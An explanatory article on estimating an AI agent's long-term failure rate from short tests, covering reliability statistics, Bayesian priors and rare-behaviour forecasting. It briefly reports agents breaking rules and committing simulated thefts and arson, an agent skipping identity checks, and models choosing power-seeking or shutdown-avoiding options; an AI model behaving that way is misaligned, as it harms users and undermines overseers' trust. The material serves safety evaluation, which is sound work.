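# Certifying long-term stability of AI behaviour from short tests

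## What a claim of long-term stability says

Developers usually test an AI system for much less time than it will run after release. The difference matters most for AI agents, systems in which a language model works through a task on its own, calling software tools, keeping notes and acting on what it finds. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) puts the length of most agent tests at minutes or hours, while the deployments it considers last weeks to months. Anyone who approves such an agent for a year of service is making a claim about a period nobody has observed yet, based on evidence from a much shorter one.

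Outside evaluators who check a new model before its release get somewhat longer, but seldom more than a few weeks. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, the longest continuous access any of them had was between two and three weeks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists three working days for the UK AI Security Institute's test of Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, and compares this with the European Union's code of practice, which recommends at least 20 business days for most such evaluations. miclchen compiled the list with an AI model and only spot-checked it, so individual entries may be wrong. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that outside testers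 often have little time, limited access and limited information. Some testers now get days where they used to get weeks, and often share one access point with a usage cap, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). The cap matters as much as the number of days, because it limits how much behaviour the testers see each day.

Suppose an agent handles 1,000 customer cases a day. Its operator tests it for 30 days, finds no serious violation of its rules, and wants to run it for another 365 days. The test covered 30,000 cases, and the year ahead will bring 365,000, about twelve times as many.

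### The five parts of the claim

A usable stability claim is that the rate of a named failure will stay below a stated limit throughout a stated period, under stated conditions and with a stated confidence. If the operator says only that the agent is stable, nobody can check the claim against events. Reliability engineers have long used a similar definition. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the classical version as the probability that a system does its job without failing, for a given period and under given operating conditions. The paper also warns that the field has not yet agreed on what counts as a failure for agents, what demands they will meet, or where their operating conditions end.

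A claim of long-term stability starts with a definition of failure. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, part of the US standards institute's statistics handbook, leaves that definition to the engineer and the customer. Failure is easy to define for a fuel pump but harder for an agent, which can reach the right result by a forbidden route. Rabanser and colleagues imagine an airline's agent that skips the identity check because the caller has volunteered a booking reference. The caller is genuine and no harm follows, but the next caller may have guessed the number. An operator who counts only harm would not record the skipped check as a failure. In the running example, a serious violation might mean paying a large refund without a supervisor's approval, or disclosing another customer's personal data, whether or not anyone complains.

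A limit of one serious violation per 10,000 cases permits 36 of them in the year. The word "throughout" also means that meeting the limit on average over the year is not enough. An agent that commits no violations for eleven months and then one per 1,000 cases in the last 30 days commits about 30 in total, or one per 12,000 cases over the year. It meets the limit on average but exceeds it tenfold in the final month.

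The deployment horizon is the longer period, or number of interactions, that the claim covers. In the example, 365 days and 365,000 cases are equivalent, but if traffic doubled, the system would reach 365,000 cases before 365 days had passed, so the operator has to choose one.

The conditions under which a claim holds are the hardest part of it to write down. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, propose that the operator specify the intended users, the kinds of input, the tools, the expected changes in context and the attacks that the system should withstand. Narrow conditions make a claim easier to support but less useful. Microsoft narrowed the conditions for its Bing Chat preview in 2023 by capping the length of conversations, after the chatbot's persona drifted during long ones.

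Confidence describes the evidence. A claim of 95% confidence means that, if the true rate were above the limit, a test like this one would come out this clean at most one time in twenty. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) stresses that confidence in a decision to deploy is not a property of the system itself. Its example is two hospitals that use the same diagnostic model and see the same 94% accuracy. One introduced the model by random assignment, logs every case where a clinician overrules it and watches for drift. The other has just the accuracy figure. Only the first hospital can defend a decision to rely on the model. Likewise, two operators may both report 30 days without a violation, though one read every transcript and the other waited for complaints.

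### Exposure, hazard rate and stationarity

The evaluation window is the period, or the number of interactions, over which someone observed the system before making the claim. Exposure is the amount of operation in a window or horizon, measured in hours, cases, steps or sessions. Failure counts mean little without exposure. For example, Pan and colleagues analysed 479 disengagements (moments when a self-driving test car left autonomous mode) from four companies in California between December 2017 and November 2019. The companies rank in a different order by raw count than by disengagements per mile.

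The hazard rate is the chance of failure in the next unit of exposure, given no failure so far. NIST compares it to a speedometer reading, which holds for one moment and may change in the next. Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines it as a limit: take the probability of failure in a short interval after time t, given survival up to t, divide by the length of the interval, and let that length shrink to zero. If R(t) is the probability of getting past time t without a failure, and f(t) the density of failure times, then

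h(t) = f(t) / R(t), and therefore R(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du).

The operator, who already has 30 clean days, needs the probability of getting from day 30 to day 395:

P(no failure by day 395, given none by day 30) = exp(−∫₃₀³⁹⁵ h(u) du).

The integral covers only the deployment, so it does not include the hazard rate during the test. The clean month of testing is therefore evidence about the year of deployment only if we assume some relation between the hazard rates in the two periods.

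The simplest such assumption is a constant hazard, which can give badly wrong predictions. NIST gives an example of fuel pumps whose failure times follow a Weibull distribution, a standard model in which the hazard may rise or fall with age. The probability that a pump fails by time t, in hours, is 1 − exp(−(t/8,000)^1.5). At 800 hours of use a year, 3.1% of the pumps fail in the first year and about 30% fail within five years. An engineer who watched only the first year and assumed a constant hazard would predict just under 15% over five years, about half the true figure.

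A process is stationary when its statistical behaviour does not change over time. If the agent's cases are also independent of one another, the hazard rate is constant, and any 30-day period is as good a sample as any other. Drift is an increase or decrease over time in how often a system behaves in a given way. The failure rate of many manufactured products follows a "bathtub" curve, as NIST describes it. It starts high, falls over the first weeks or months, stays level for a long period, and then rises as parts wear out. Testing such a product for only its first month would overestimate its failure rate in the middle years and would not reveal the later rise.

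Something similar happened in the simulation that Akkil and colleagues ran, where ten agents shared a virtual town for 15 days. In the town with a mixture of models, thefts, assaults and arson mounted quickly and then levelled off, so the first few days would have given too high a rate for the rest. (Only three of the ten agents survived to the end, which may account for part of the levelling.)

Strictly, the hazard rate applies only to a first failure. If an operator repairs the agent and keeps using it, NIST uses the term "repair rate" for the mean number of failures per unit of time. This rate can also rise or fall as the system ages.

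### Three meanings of "longer"

A deployment can be longer than a test because it contains more cases. If the agent carries nothing over from one case to the next, a year of work is many short jobs, and the operator can enlarge the test by running more copies of the agent at once.

It can also contain longer single tasks, where an early mistake has more steps in which to do damage. The best-known measure of task length is the "time horizon" that METR, a research group that tests AI models, publishes for new models. It is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* points out that this is not the time for which an agent can act by itself. METR (2026) describes it as the amount of serial human labour that a model can replace. An agent might do an eight-hour job in twenty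 minutes, and its success would be no evidence about how it behaves over eight hours of running, let alone a year. The evidence is thin even for long tasks. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on the subject, lists whether reliability over long horizons scales at all as an open question.

The remaining meaning of "long-term" is more calendar time with accumulated state. Agent state is everything that changes while the model's weights (the numbers fixed in training) stay the same: the text in its context window, its memory, its files, its tools and its surroundings. *Agentopia on a Consumer GPU* (2026) describes three runs of a small simulated society, each meant to last 52 simulated weeks. Two runs finished, but the third stopped in week 51 because its prompt had reached the configured context limit. In a 50-week test, all three would have finished.

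These meanings can overlap in one deployment. If the customer-service agent forgets each customer at the end of the day, running it for longer mainly means more cases. If it keeps notes, it also accumulates state. A dispute that lasts six weeks adds a longer single task.

### A thousand copies for a day, one copy for a thousand days

Both arrangements produce 1,000 copy-days of exposure, and it is tempting to treat them as equal. With independent copies, the probability of seeing no failure is

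exp(−1,000 × ∫₀¹ h(u) du) for a thousand copies run for one day, and

exp(−∫₀¹⁰⁰⁰ h(u) du) for one copy run for a thousand days.

Testing a thousand copies of a system for one day each gives the same failure rate as testing one copy for a thousand days if the hazard, meaning the chance of failure per day for a system that has not yet failed, is constant. If the hazard changes over time, the two rates agree only by luck, because the thousand copies are tested only on their first day.

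The US Federal Aviation Administration issued an urgent order about the Boeing 787 (Federal Register, 2015) because a software counter in each generator control unit overflowed after 248 days of continuous power, putting the unit into a failsafe mode. If the four main units had been started together, they would all enter this mode at the same time, and the aircraft would lose all alternating-current power, whatever the phase of flight. Redundancy gave no protection in that case because all four units ran the same software and had been running for the same time. Testing a thousand of these aircraft for a day each, or even for 247 days each, would not have revealed the fault.

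Laboratory testing found the fault. The order required airlines to switch the power off at least every 120 days, which kept the counter from reaching its limit. In 2018, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* replaced that routine with new software. If the agent in the running example had a fault with the same delay and ran without a restart from the first day of its test, the fault would appear on day 218 of the deployment.

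Besides being the same age, copies share a model and the conditions they run in. Pan and colleagues found in experiments that agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so it is a mistake to multiply their separate success rates as though they were independent. A thousand copies run on the same day also encounter the same news, tool versions and state of the company's database.

One copy run for a thousand days is also an imperfect substitute for many copies, because it has only one order of events and one set of notes. A different early accident might have changed its later behaviour. A test for slow faults therefore needs several long runs, which is the most expensive kind of test.

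### Why behaviour can change while the weights stay fixed

Agent state is the most direct cause, because the notes an agent writes one day become part of its input the next. Researchers have measured agents getting worse over long runs. Users also change, as new groups of customers arrive and existing ones learn which requests the agent will grant. Prices, laws and seasons change too.

The operator's updates to the surrounding system can have the same effect. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure. The language model presents it as current, the technician accepts it, and a wrong repair follows, although no single component seems to have failed. The surroundings also include other agents. In a simulation by Akkil and colleagues, agents running on the same model, Grok 4.1 Fast, broke explicit rules in 4.6% of their actions when every agent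 in the town used that model, and in 0.4% when they lived among agents running on other models. The figures come from one representative run of each town, so the exact ratio deserves little weight.

A thirty-day test is more likely to reveal the effects of some of these causes than others. In the running example, the test month included new customers every day, one month-end and perhaps one software update. It probably missed the busiest season of the year, and it did not show how the agent behaves with notes from 200,000 earlier cases in its memory.

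## What a run without failures shows about the time ahead

The operator in the running example has 30,000 clean cases and wants to know what they imply for the next 365,000. This is easiest to answer if nothing changes. Suppose every case has the same small probability p of a serious violation, no case affects another, and the reviewers notice every violation. In practice, all three assumptions are wrong to some degree, but they make it possible to work out how much a clean test can establish on its own.

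### The rule of three

If each case has probability p of a violation, the probability of n clean cases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high violation rate makes a long clean run unlikely. To find the highest rate that the test has not ruled out at 95% confidence, set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it when n is above about 30. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. Regulators expect drug companies to apply the rule when a suspected side effect never appeared in the trials.

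For 30,000 clean cases the bound is 1 in 10,000, or about 36 violations in the year. The clean month is therefore just long enough to support the limit in the example, if the rate stays the same for the rest of the year. The bound rises to 4.6/n, or about 56 violations, at 99% confidence and falls to 0.69/n, or about eight, at 50%.

The same arithmetic appears in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces the standard's table of the failure-free history that existing software needs. For systems that act only when called upon, 95% confidence requires 30,000 demands without a failure at the third of the standard's four safety levels and 300,000 at the highest.

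*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking, when a study reports zero events, how thoroughly the investigators looked and how many patients they followed for how long. Thoroughness matters as much as the amount of follow-up. If the operator's reviewers catch only half of all violations, the chance that a case produces a recorded violation is p/2, and the bound on p doubles to 6/n. The same month with no recorded violations then allows for about 73 violations in the year.

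Stricter limits require much longer tests. To show with 95% confidence that the agent will average at most one violation a year, the operator would need about 1.1 million cases without a violation, or three years of testing at 1,000 cases a day.

### The chance of a clean year

The rule of three puts an upper limit on the violation rate, but the operator may prefer to know the probability that the whole year will pass without a violation. The 95% in the rule is not that probability. Calculating the probability of a year without violations requires a Bayesian method, which starts from a prior (a probability distribution over the possible values of p before the test) and updates it with the test results.

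The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The probability that the next m cases are clean, given n clean ones, is the probability of n + m clean cases divided by the probability of n:

∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵐ dp / ∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

With n = 30,000 and m = 365,000, this is 30,001/395,001, or about 7.6%. Even after a test with no failures, the operator should expect at least one serious violation during the year.

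Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derived the equivalent result for continuous running time. After a period t₀ without failure, the probability of surviving a further period t is t₀/(t₀ + t). The chance of surviving another period of the same length is therefore one half, so thirty days without failure give even odds of thirty more. Without other evidence, an assessor who wants even odds of a billion hours without failure must first observe a billion hours without failure.

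A uniform prior gives half its weight to agents that fail more often than they succeed, which is an odd thing to believe about a tested product. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for an assessor with little information, puts more weight on very low failure rates and raises the chance of a clean year to about 28%. Both calculations use the same clean cases, so the fourfold difference comes entirely from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini concede that their own "ignorant" prior is unrealistic, but argue that disputes over the prior cannot close the gap between what their field requires and what testing can show, which is often several powers of ten.

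### Failure rates too low to test

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test an aircraft system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour mission. Such a system has a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. If a tester runs n units at once and replaces any that fail, the expected wait for the first failure is 10¹⁰/n hours, or about 1.14 million years with one unit and 114 years with 10,000. Testing would need to take even longer, because a single failure is too little data for a decision with acceptable error rates.

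Butler and Finelli assumed that a tester could rarely afford more than ten units, because fault-tolerant flight computers are expensive. An AI agent is much cheaper to copy. A million copies would cut the expected wait to about 14 months, but only if their test cases resembled real work and their failures were independent. Running tests faster than real time can also help, at least for systems that receive new inputs slowly.

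Driverless cars pose the same problem. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock, in the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, calculated that a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing that the fleet was 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it was real, would take about 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same hundred cars.

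These distances apply to deaths. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show a rate no higher than the human rate, and the same fleet could drive that far in two months. Whether a short test is long enough therefore depends heavily on which failure the claim is about. Waymo's driverless cars have since driven on the order of 275 million miles, but in public service rather than in a test before release.

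Developers usually repair the failures they find, which should make the system more reliable. Littlewood and Strigini used failure data from a command and control system to examine whether one can fit a curve to this improvement and extrapolate it. After the 40th failure and repair, the total running time was 6,380 units and the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289. After the 130th, the figures were 74,364 and 1,054. Testing time had grown almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to failure had grown less than fourfold.

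Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later repair removes a fault that would have caused trouble less often, and the next one takes longer to find. In one cited set of large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures can give confidence that it hasn't.

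Butler and Finelli tried the extrapolation on a small program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six repairs. Even if the trend held perfectly, the developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aircraft requirement, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

In this work, Littlewood and Strigini showed how much failure-free operation each claim needs at each level of confidence, and left readers to judge whether that much was feasible. Later writers often cited it as proof that nobody can demonstrate a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, a reading that Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. For the agent in the running example, showing that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000 takes a month of failure-free operation, and showing that it is below 1 in 100,000 takes ten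 months, unless the operator runs several copies side by side.

### Adding what was known before the test

An assessor usually has some evidence before the test starts. The operator may have run an earlier version for a year, or may have added a fixed rule outside the model that blocks large refunds unless a supervisor approves them. The assessment should use this evidence, but Bayesian methods normally require a complete prior, and few people can honestly say how likely they think every possible failure rate is. If they choose a prior for convenience, it adds unchecked assumptions, and after a test with no failures the result may depend mostly on those assumptions.

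Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial description of the assessor's prior beliefs. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) assume that the assessor is confident to degree θ that the failure rate is no higher than some target ε, and certain that it is no lower than some tiny floor, since even a perfect car can have a tyre burst. Infinitely many priors fit these two statements. The method finds the one that gives the least support to the claim and reports the resulting confidence.

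Suppose the claim is that the rate is at most L, where L is higher than ε. After a clean test, the worst prior puts probability on just two rates. All of θ sits at ε, the highest rate in the favourable range, because a system there is the least likely of the good ones to produce a clean run. The remaining 1 − θ sits just above L. Of all the rates that would make the claim false, that one is the most likely to produce a clean run and so the hardest to rule out. Bayes' theorem then gives

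confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − L)ⁿ].

Zhao and colleagues applied the formula to the comparison with human drivers. If engineers are 90% confident before road testing that their cars are a hundred times safer than people, 69 million miles without a death are enough for 95% confidence that the cars are at least as safe. This is a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's distance. If the engineers are only 10% confident, they need 476 million miles. No mileage can support a limit below the target ε in either case, because the engineers have stated no belief about lower rates.

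After a failure, the method also requires much more testing than a uniform prior does. In one example, after a single death, the cars need 3.9 billion miles to support a claim that would take 1.15 billion under a uniform prior.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, applied the same approach to the probability of future clean runs. Under a uniform prior, 4,602 clean demands give a 99% chance that the next 46 will be clean too. Salako and Muhammad then kept only the probabilities that this prior assigns to three ranges of failure rate, and looked for the worst case consistent with them. The number of clean demands needed rose to between about 39,000 and 47,000, depending on where they drew the boundaries between the ranges. Using the full uniform prior therefore reduces the testing by roughly nine-tenths,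 but there might be no evidence for the prior's detailed shape.

Partial beliefs can also be used when a system is updated. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million clean miles and then receives an update. If the engineers are certain that the new version is no worse, all the old miles count towards it. If they are 99% confident, they need another 19 million clean miles to support the same claim. If they are 80% confident, they need about 170 million. That is more than the original version needed from the start, partly because the engineers had a strong belief about how safe that version was and can only compare the new one with it. An operator who updates an agent during its year of service faces a similar calculation, even if the change looks harmless.

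### How much of the claim rests on the prior

The obvious objection is that the certificate only repeats the opinion the assessor started with. The running example shows when this happens. In the middle column of the table below, the operator starts with some confidence that the agent's violation rate is at most 1 in 100,000 and wants to claim a limit of 1 in 10,000. In the right-hand column, the operator starts with the same confidence that the rate is at most 1 in a million and wants to claim a limit of 1 in 365,000, or one violation a year. Both columns give the worst-case confidence in the claimed limit after 30,000 cases without a violation.

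| Confidence before the test | After the test, limit 1 in 10,000 | After the test, limit 1 in 365,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62% | 10.5% |
| 50% | 94% | 51% |
| 90% | 99% | 90.5% |

A month without violations is good evidence that the agent meets the looser limit, because an agent just above that limit would have committed about three. It is weak evidence for the stricter limit. An agent just above that one would have averaged only 0.08 violations in the month, so a clean result was likely whether or not the claim was true. The result raises the operator's confidence in the stricter limit only from 90% to 90.5%.

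Littlewood and Strigini give a more extreme example in their 1993 paper. An assessor wants to conclude, after a system runs for 1,000 hours without failure, that it has an even chance of running for a million hours. One prior that leads to this conclusion already puts that chance at 46% before the test.

A good development record gives useful but modest support for such a strong belief. If a team's last ten products all met their targets, and we start with no other view about the team's success rate, the formula (n + 1)/(n + 2) gives a probability of 11/12, or 92%, that the next one will too. This also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini found no accepted measure of similarity for software.

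In *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) propose basing the prior on evidence gathered while developers build a neural network, such as mathematical checks of how it responds to small changes in its inputs. They list deriving a failure rate for the whole system from such evidence as an open problem. The most convincing prior evidence for an agent probably concerns the simple parts around it, such as a rule that blocks large refunds. Engineers can examine such a rule line by line, which nobody can yet do with a language model.

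A prior can include some confidence that the system has no faults. This makes sense for a short shutdown program in a nuclear plant, but is much harder to defend for software that relies on machine learning. If the operator nevertheless thought it 50% likely that the agent would never commit a violation, and assumed nothing else, the chance of a year without violations after the test would be at least about 58%. If the operator thought it 90% likely, the chance would be at least about 92%.

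Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that the partial prior will strongly influence the result for very demanding requirements, so the objection is correct for strict limits. The method is still better than an informal judgement of the same evidence, because the assessor has to write the belief down, and a critic can then ask what supports it and recalculate with a lower figure. A certificate based on such a calculation should state the confidence both before and after the test.

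### When more clean runs lower confidence

All these calculations treat the test cases as independent. If an assessor has even a slight doubt about this, a longer clean run can eventually reduce confidence in the system. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, proved this for a model with two unknowns: the failure rate, and the probability that one failure directly follows another. When that probability is higher than the failure rate, failures come in clusters and so do successes. In the extreme case, every test repeats the outcome of the first one. A system with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would then have a 99.99% chance of passing any number of tests.

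Suppose the operator is 75% confident before the test that the agent's violation rate is at most 1 in 100,000, and wants to claim that it is at most 1 in 10,000. The operator also allows a 5% chance that the test cases are linked in this extreme way. Worst-case confidence in the claim rises to about 90% after roughly 35,000 clean cases. It then falls to 85% after 100,000 and 43% after 300,000.

The decline makes sense because even a good agent, with a violation rate of 1 in 100,000, should commit about three violations in 300,000 cases. If the record shows none, a test that cannot reveal violations starts to become a better explanation than a good agent. Salako and Zhao mention that this can happen if the test cases are easier than real work or if the procedure for judging the answers misses failures. For an AI agent, the judge is often another model, which may overlook the same errors as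 the agent.

Confidence does not always fall as a run without failures gets longer. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), Salako and Zhao show that it levels off if the system may be entirely free of faults, because a long clean record remains plausible for a good system. They also found situations in which a record with a few failures supports more confidence than one with none, because the failures show that the tests were not all repeating the same outcome.

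The falling curve comes from a deliberately pessimistic reading of the evidence, so it is better understood as a warning about the test than as a forecast about the agent. More cases of the same kind cannot remove the doubt about the test, but the operator could plant known violations among the transcripts and count how many the reviewers find, or compare the test cases with a sample of real ones. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argued in 2011 that as computers made large simulated tests easier to run, doubts about the test equipment and the judging of results began to limit what assessors could claim.

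Daniels and Tudor reject the assumption of a constant failure probability for most software. They describe a program that works 65,535 times and fails on the next run because of a counter overflow like the one in the Boeing 787. Just before that run, the rule of three would put the failure rate at no more than about 1 in 22,000. In another example, a program that mishandles 29 February starts on 1 March 2016 and runs without an error for 35,040 hours, until the leap day in 2020.

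Both examples are consistent with the rule of three, which holds only for independent trials with a constant probability of failure, but they show that an assessor cannot tell from a clean record whether those conditions hold. Butler and Finelli write in a footnote that if the probability of failure varies during a mission, a tester has to estimate it separately for each point that matters, each time putting the system into a state it might have reached by then. This takes even more testing than their million years. For the agent in the running example, it would mean testing copies that already hold three, six or eleven months of notes.

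## Predicting failures too rare to appear in the test

The 3/n bound treats all clean cases alike, whether the agent was nowhere near a violation or would probably have committed one if it had handled the same case fifty times. If the operator can measure how likely a violation was in each case, even a test with no failures gives some evidence about future failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) built a forecasting method on this idea in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*.

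### From clean answers to a forecast

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can get a different answer each time. The elicitation probability of a query is the probability that one sampled answer to it shows a given behaviour. It is often small but not zero. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models more than 300 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

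Jones and colleagues measure the elicitation probability p of every test query and convert it to a score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log p).

A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, one in 10,000 has −2.22, and one half has 0.37. The scale has no upper end, so extending a line on it never gives a probability above 1.

Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Under certain conditions, extreme value theory (the branch of statistics that deals with maxima) predicts that log S falls in a straight line among the highest scores. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test by least squares:

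log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

They then extend it. The score that one query in n exceeds is

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a,

and converting it back gives the forecast for the worst of n queries, exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

Suppose the operator in the running example measures 1,000 test cases. The highest probability of a serious violation is one in 10,000, the tenth highest is one in a million, and the scores between them lie on a straight line. If the agent handled each case once, only about one test in 6,000 would contain a violation, so the operator would almost certainly see none. The fitted line has a ≈ −5.68 and b ≈ −19.5. The probability rises from 10⁻⁶ at the top hundredth of cases to 10⁻⁴ at the top thousandth, so the exponent shrinks by a third. If the line stays straight, each further tenfold increase in cases shrinks the exponent by a third of its current size.

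| Number of cases | Forecast probability of a violation in the worst case |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 365,000 | 1 in 26 |

Over all the cases in the year, the expected number of violations is 0.5, and the chance of at least one is a little over one in three. From the same 1,000 clean cases, the 3/n bound gives only an upper limit of about 1,100 violations a year. The improvement depends on the line staying straight and on ten measurements. If the ten highest probabilities had ranged from one in a million to one in 1,000, the forecast for the year's worst case would have been 31% instead of 4%.

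### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main experiment, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics and measured the probability that a model would give one particular harmful answer to each. They treated sets of 100 to 1,000 queries as the test and sets of 10,000 to 90,000 as the deployment, and compared the forecast with the highest probability in the deployment set. Their baseline was a log-normal model, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, so it extrapolates from typical queries as well as the most dangerous ones.

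The straight-line forecasts of the worst query missed by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 for the baseline (a factor of about 250). They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline, which matters because an underestimate gives false reassurance. Across all test sizes, 72% of the straight-line forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The paper's introduction reports 86% for misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000.

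Some forecasts were off by much more than these averages. If 72% were off by at most one order of magnitude and the overall average error was 1.7 orders, the remaining 28% must have been off by more than three orders on average.

Jones and colleagues also forecast other quantities, including how often a model answering multiple-choice questions would choose a misaligned option, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The table gives the average forecast errors in orders of magnitude.

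| Quantity forecast | Straight line | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of one particular harmful answer | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability of a harmful keyword | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one particular harmful answer, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest probability of a misaligned choice | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

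A particular sentence is a poor measure of harm because a model can give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues therefore sampled 100 to 500 full answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained the key information. Forecasts for up to 10,000 queries were off by 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for reusing the highest probability in the test. Part of the improvement probably comes from the measurement itself, because a hundred samples cannot measure probabilities far below 1 in 100, which leaves less room for large errors.

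### Measuring very small probabilities

A model's word probabilities give the exact chance of one fixed answer in a single pass. But an agent can break a rule in many different ways, so its operator would have to run each case many times and count the violations. If violations occur once per million runs, this would take far too many runs to be practical.

Importance sampling reduces the number of samples needed by making the failure more common and then correcting for the change. Angell and colleagues add a vector to the model's internal activations that makes harmful answers more likely, then sample from the altered model. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose the altered model gives harmful answers 10% of the time, and each is 1,000 times more likely than under the original. Then 500 samples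 contain about 50 harmful answers, each with a weight of 1/1,000. The weights add up to about 0.05, so the estimated rate of harmful answers from the original model is 0.05/500, or one in 10,000. In their tests, they matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

This requires access to the model's weights, which an operator who rents a model usually lacks. It also requires an altered model that fails in the same ways as the original. If the altered model rarely produces some kind of failure, most estimates will be too low. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such methods reproduce real failures by collecting a billion answers from a small model and comparing the failures among them with those each method generates. No method reproduced the failures faithfully while using little compute. Special prompts and altered activations used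 little, but the failures they produced differed a good deal from the model's own. Training on real examples worked better but took about a million model runs, most of them to find the examples.

Another approach resembles stratified sampling, which divides a population into groups and samples each separately. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, stop the model at several points in an answer and sort the unfinished answers into groups by how likely they seem to end badly. They generate about the same number of continuations from each group, even if it has only a small share of the total probability. They use weights to account for that share, so the estimate is unbiased however they form the groups.

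Liu and colleagues tested this on a story prompt that led to a toxic ending about once in 80,000 times. Averaged over 40 runs, the best versions gave estimates within about 4% of the true rate, while the estimate from Angell and colleagues' method was 35% too high. But estimates from single runs varied by more than the rate itself, and the best version was only about twice as efficient as direct sampling. With random groups, the method was about a fifth as efficient as direct sampling. Its clearest advantage was on another prompt, when they widened the definition of a toxic ending and reused the old samples. The best grouped estimates stayed within about 2% of the true rate, while the importance-sampling estimate was about 58% too low because the altered model had produced mainly endings that fit the original definition.

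For even rarer events, Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, use multilevel splitting, which breaks a tiny probability into a product of larger ones. A one-in-a-million event can be split into six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance once the previous one has happened. They estimated how often random inputs would make a given word a small model's top prediction, at rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Older importance-sampling methods often found no such input and returned zero. Another older method, which recombines parts of the model's internal states, tended to overestimate. Splitting was usually the most accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, but the method that overestimated did better when underestimates were penalised heavily, which is probably the more relevant comparison for a safety certificate.

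None of these experiments involved an agent that works through a long case with tools. Angell and colleagues outline an extension to conversations, which would need a model of how users respond. Deliberately causing severe failures can also be dangerous, as *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) points out, so an operator would have to do it away from real accounts and customers.

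### When the line bends

Even with exact probabilities, the shape of the tail would be uncertain. In extreme value theory, a tail can fall exponentially, fall more slowly (a heavier tail), or stop at an upper limit. The straight line fits only the exponential kind. If the scores have a heavier tail, the forecast will tend to be too low, and if they have a lighter one, too high. Jones and colleagues expect a straight line by analogy with training, where a model's error falls predictably with the amount of optimisation. Searching through more queries for the worst one is also a kind of optimisation. The analogy makes the assumption plausible but does not prove it for any particular model or behaviour.

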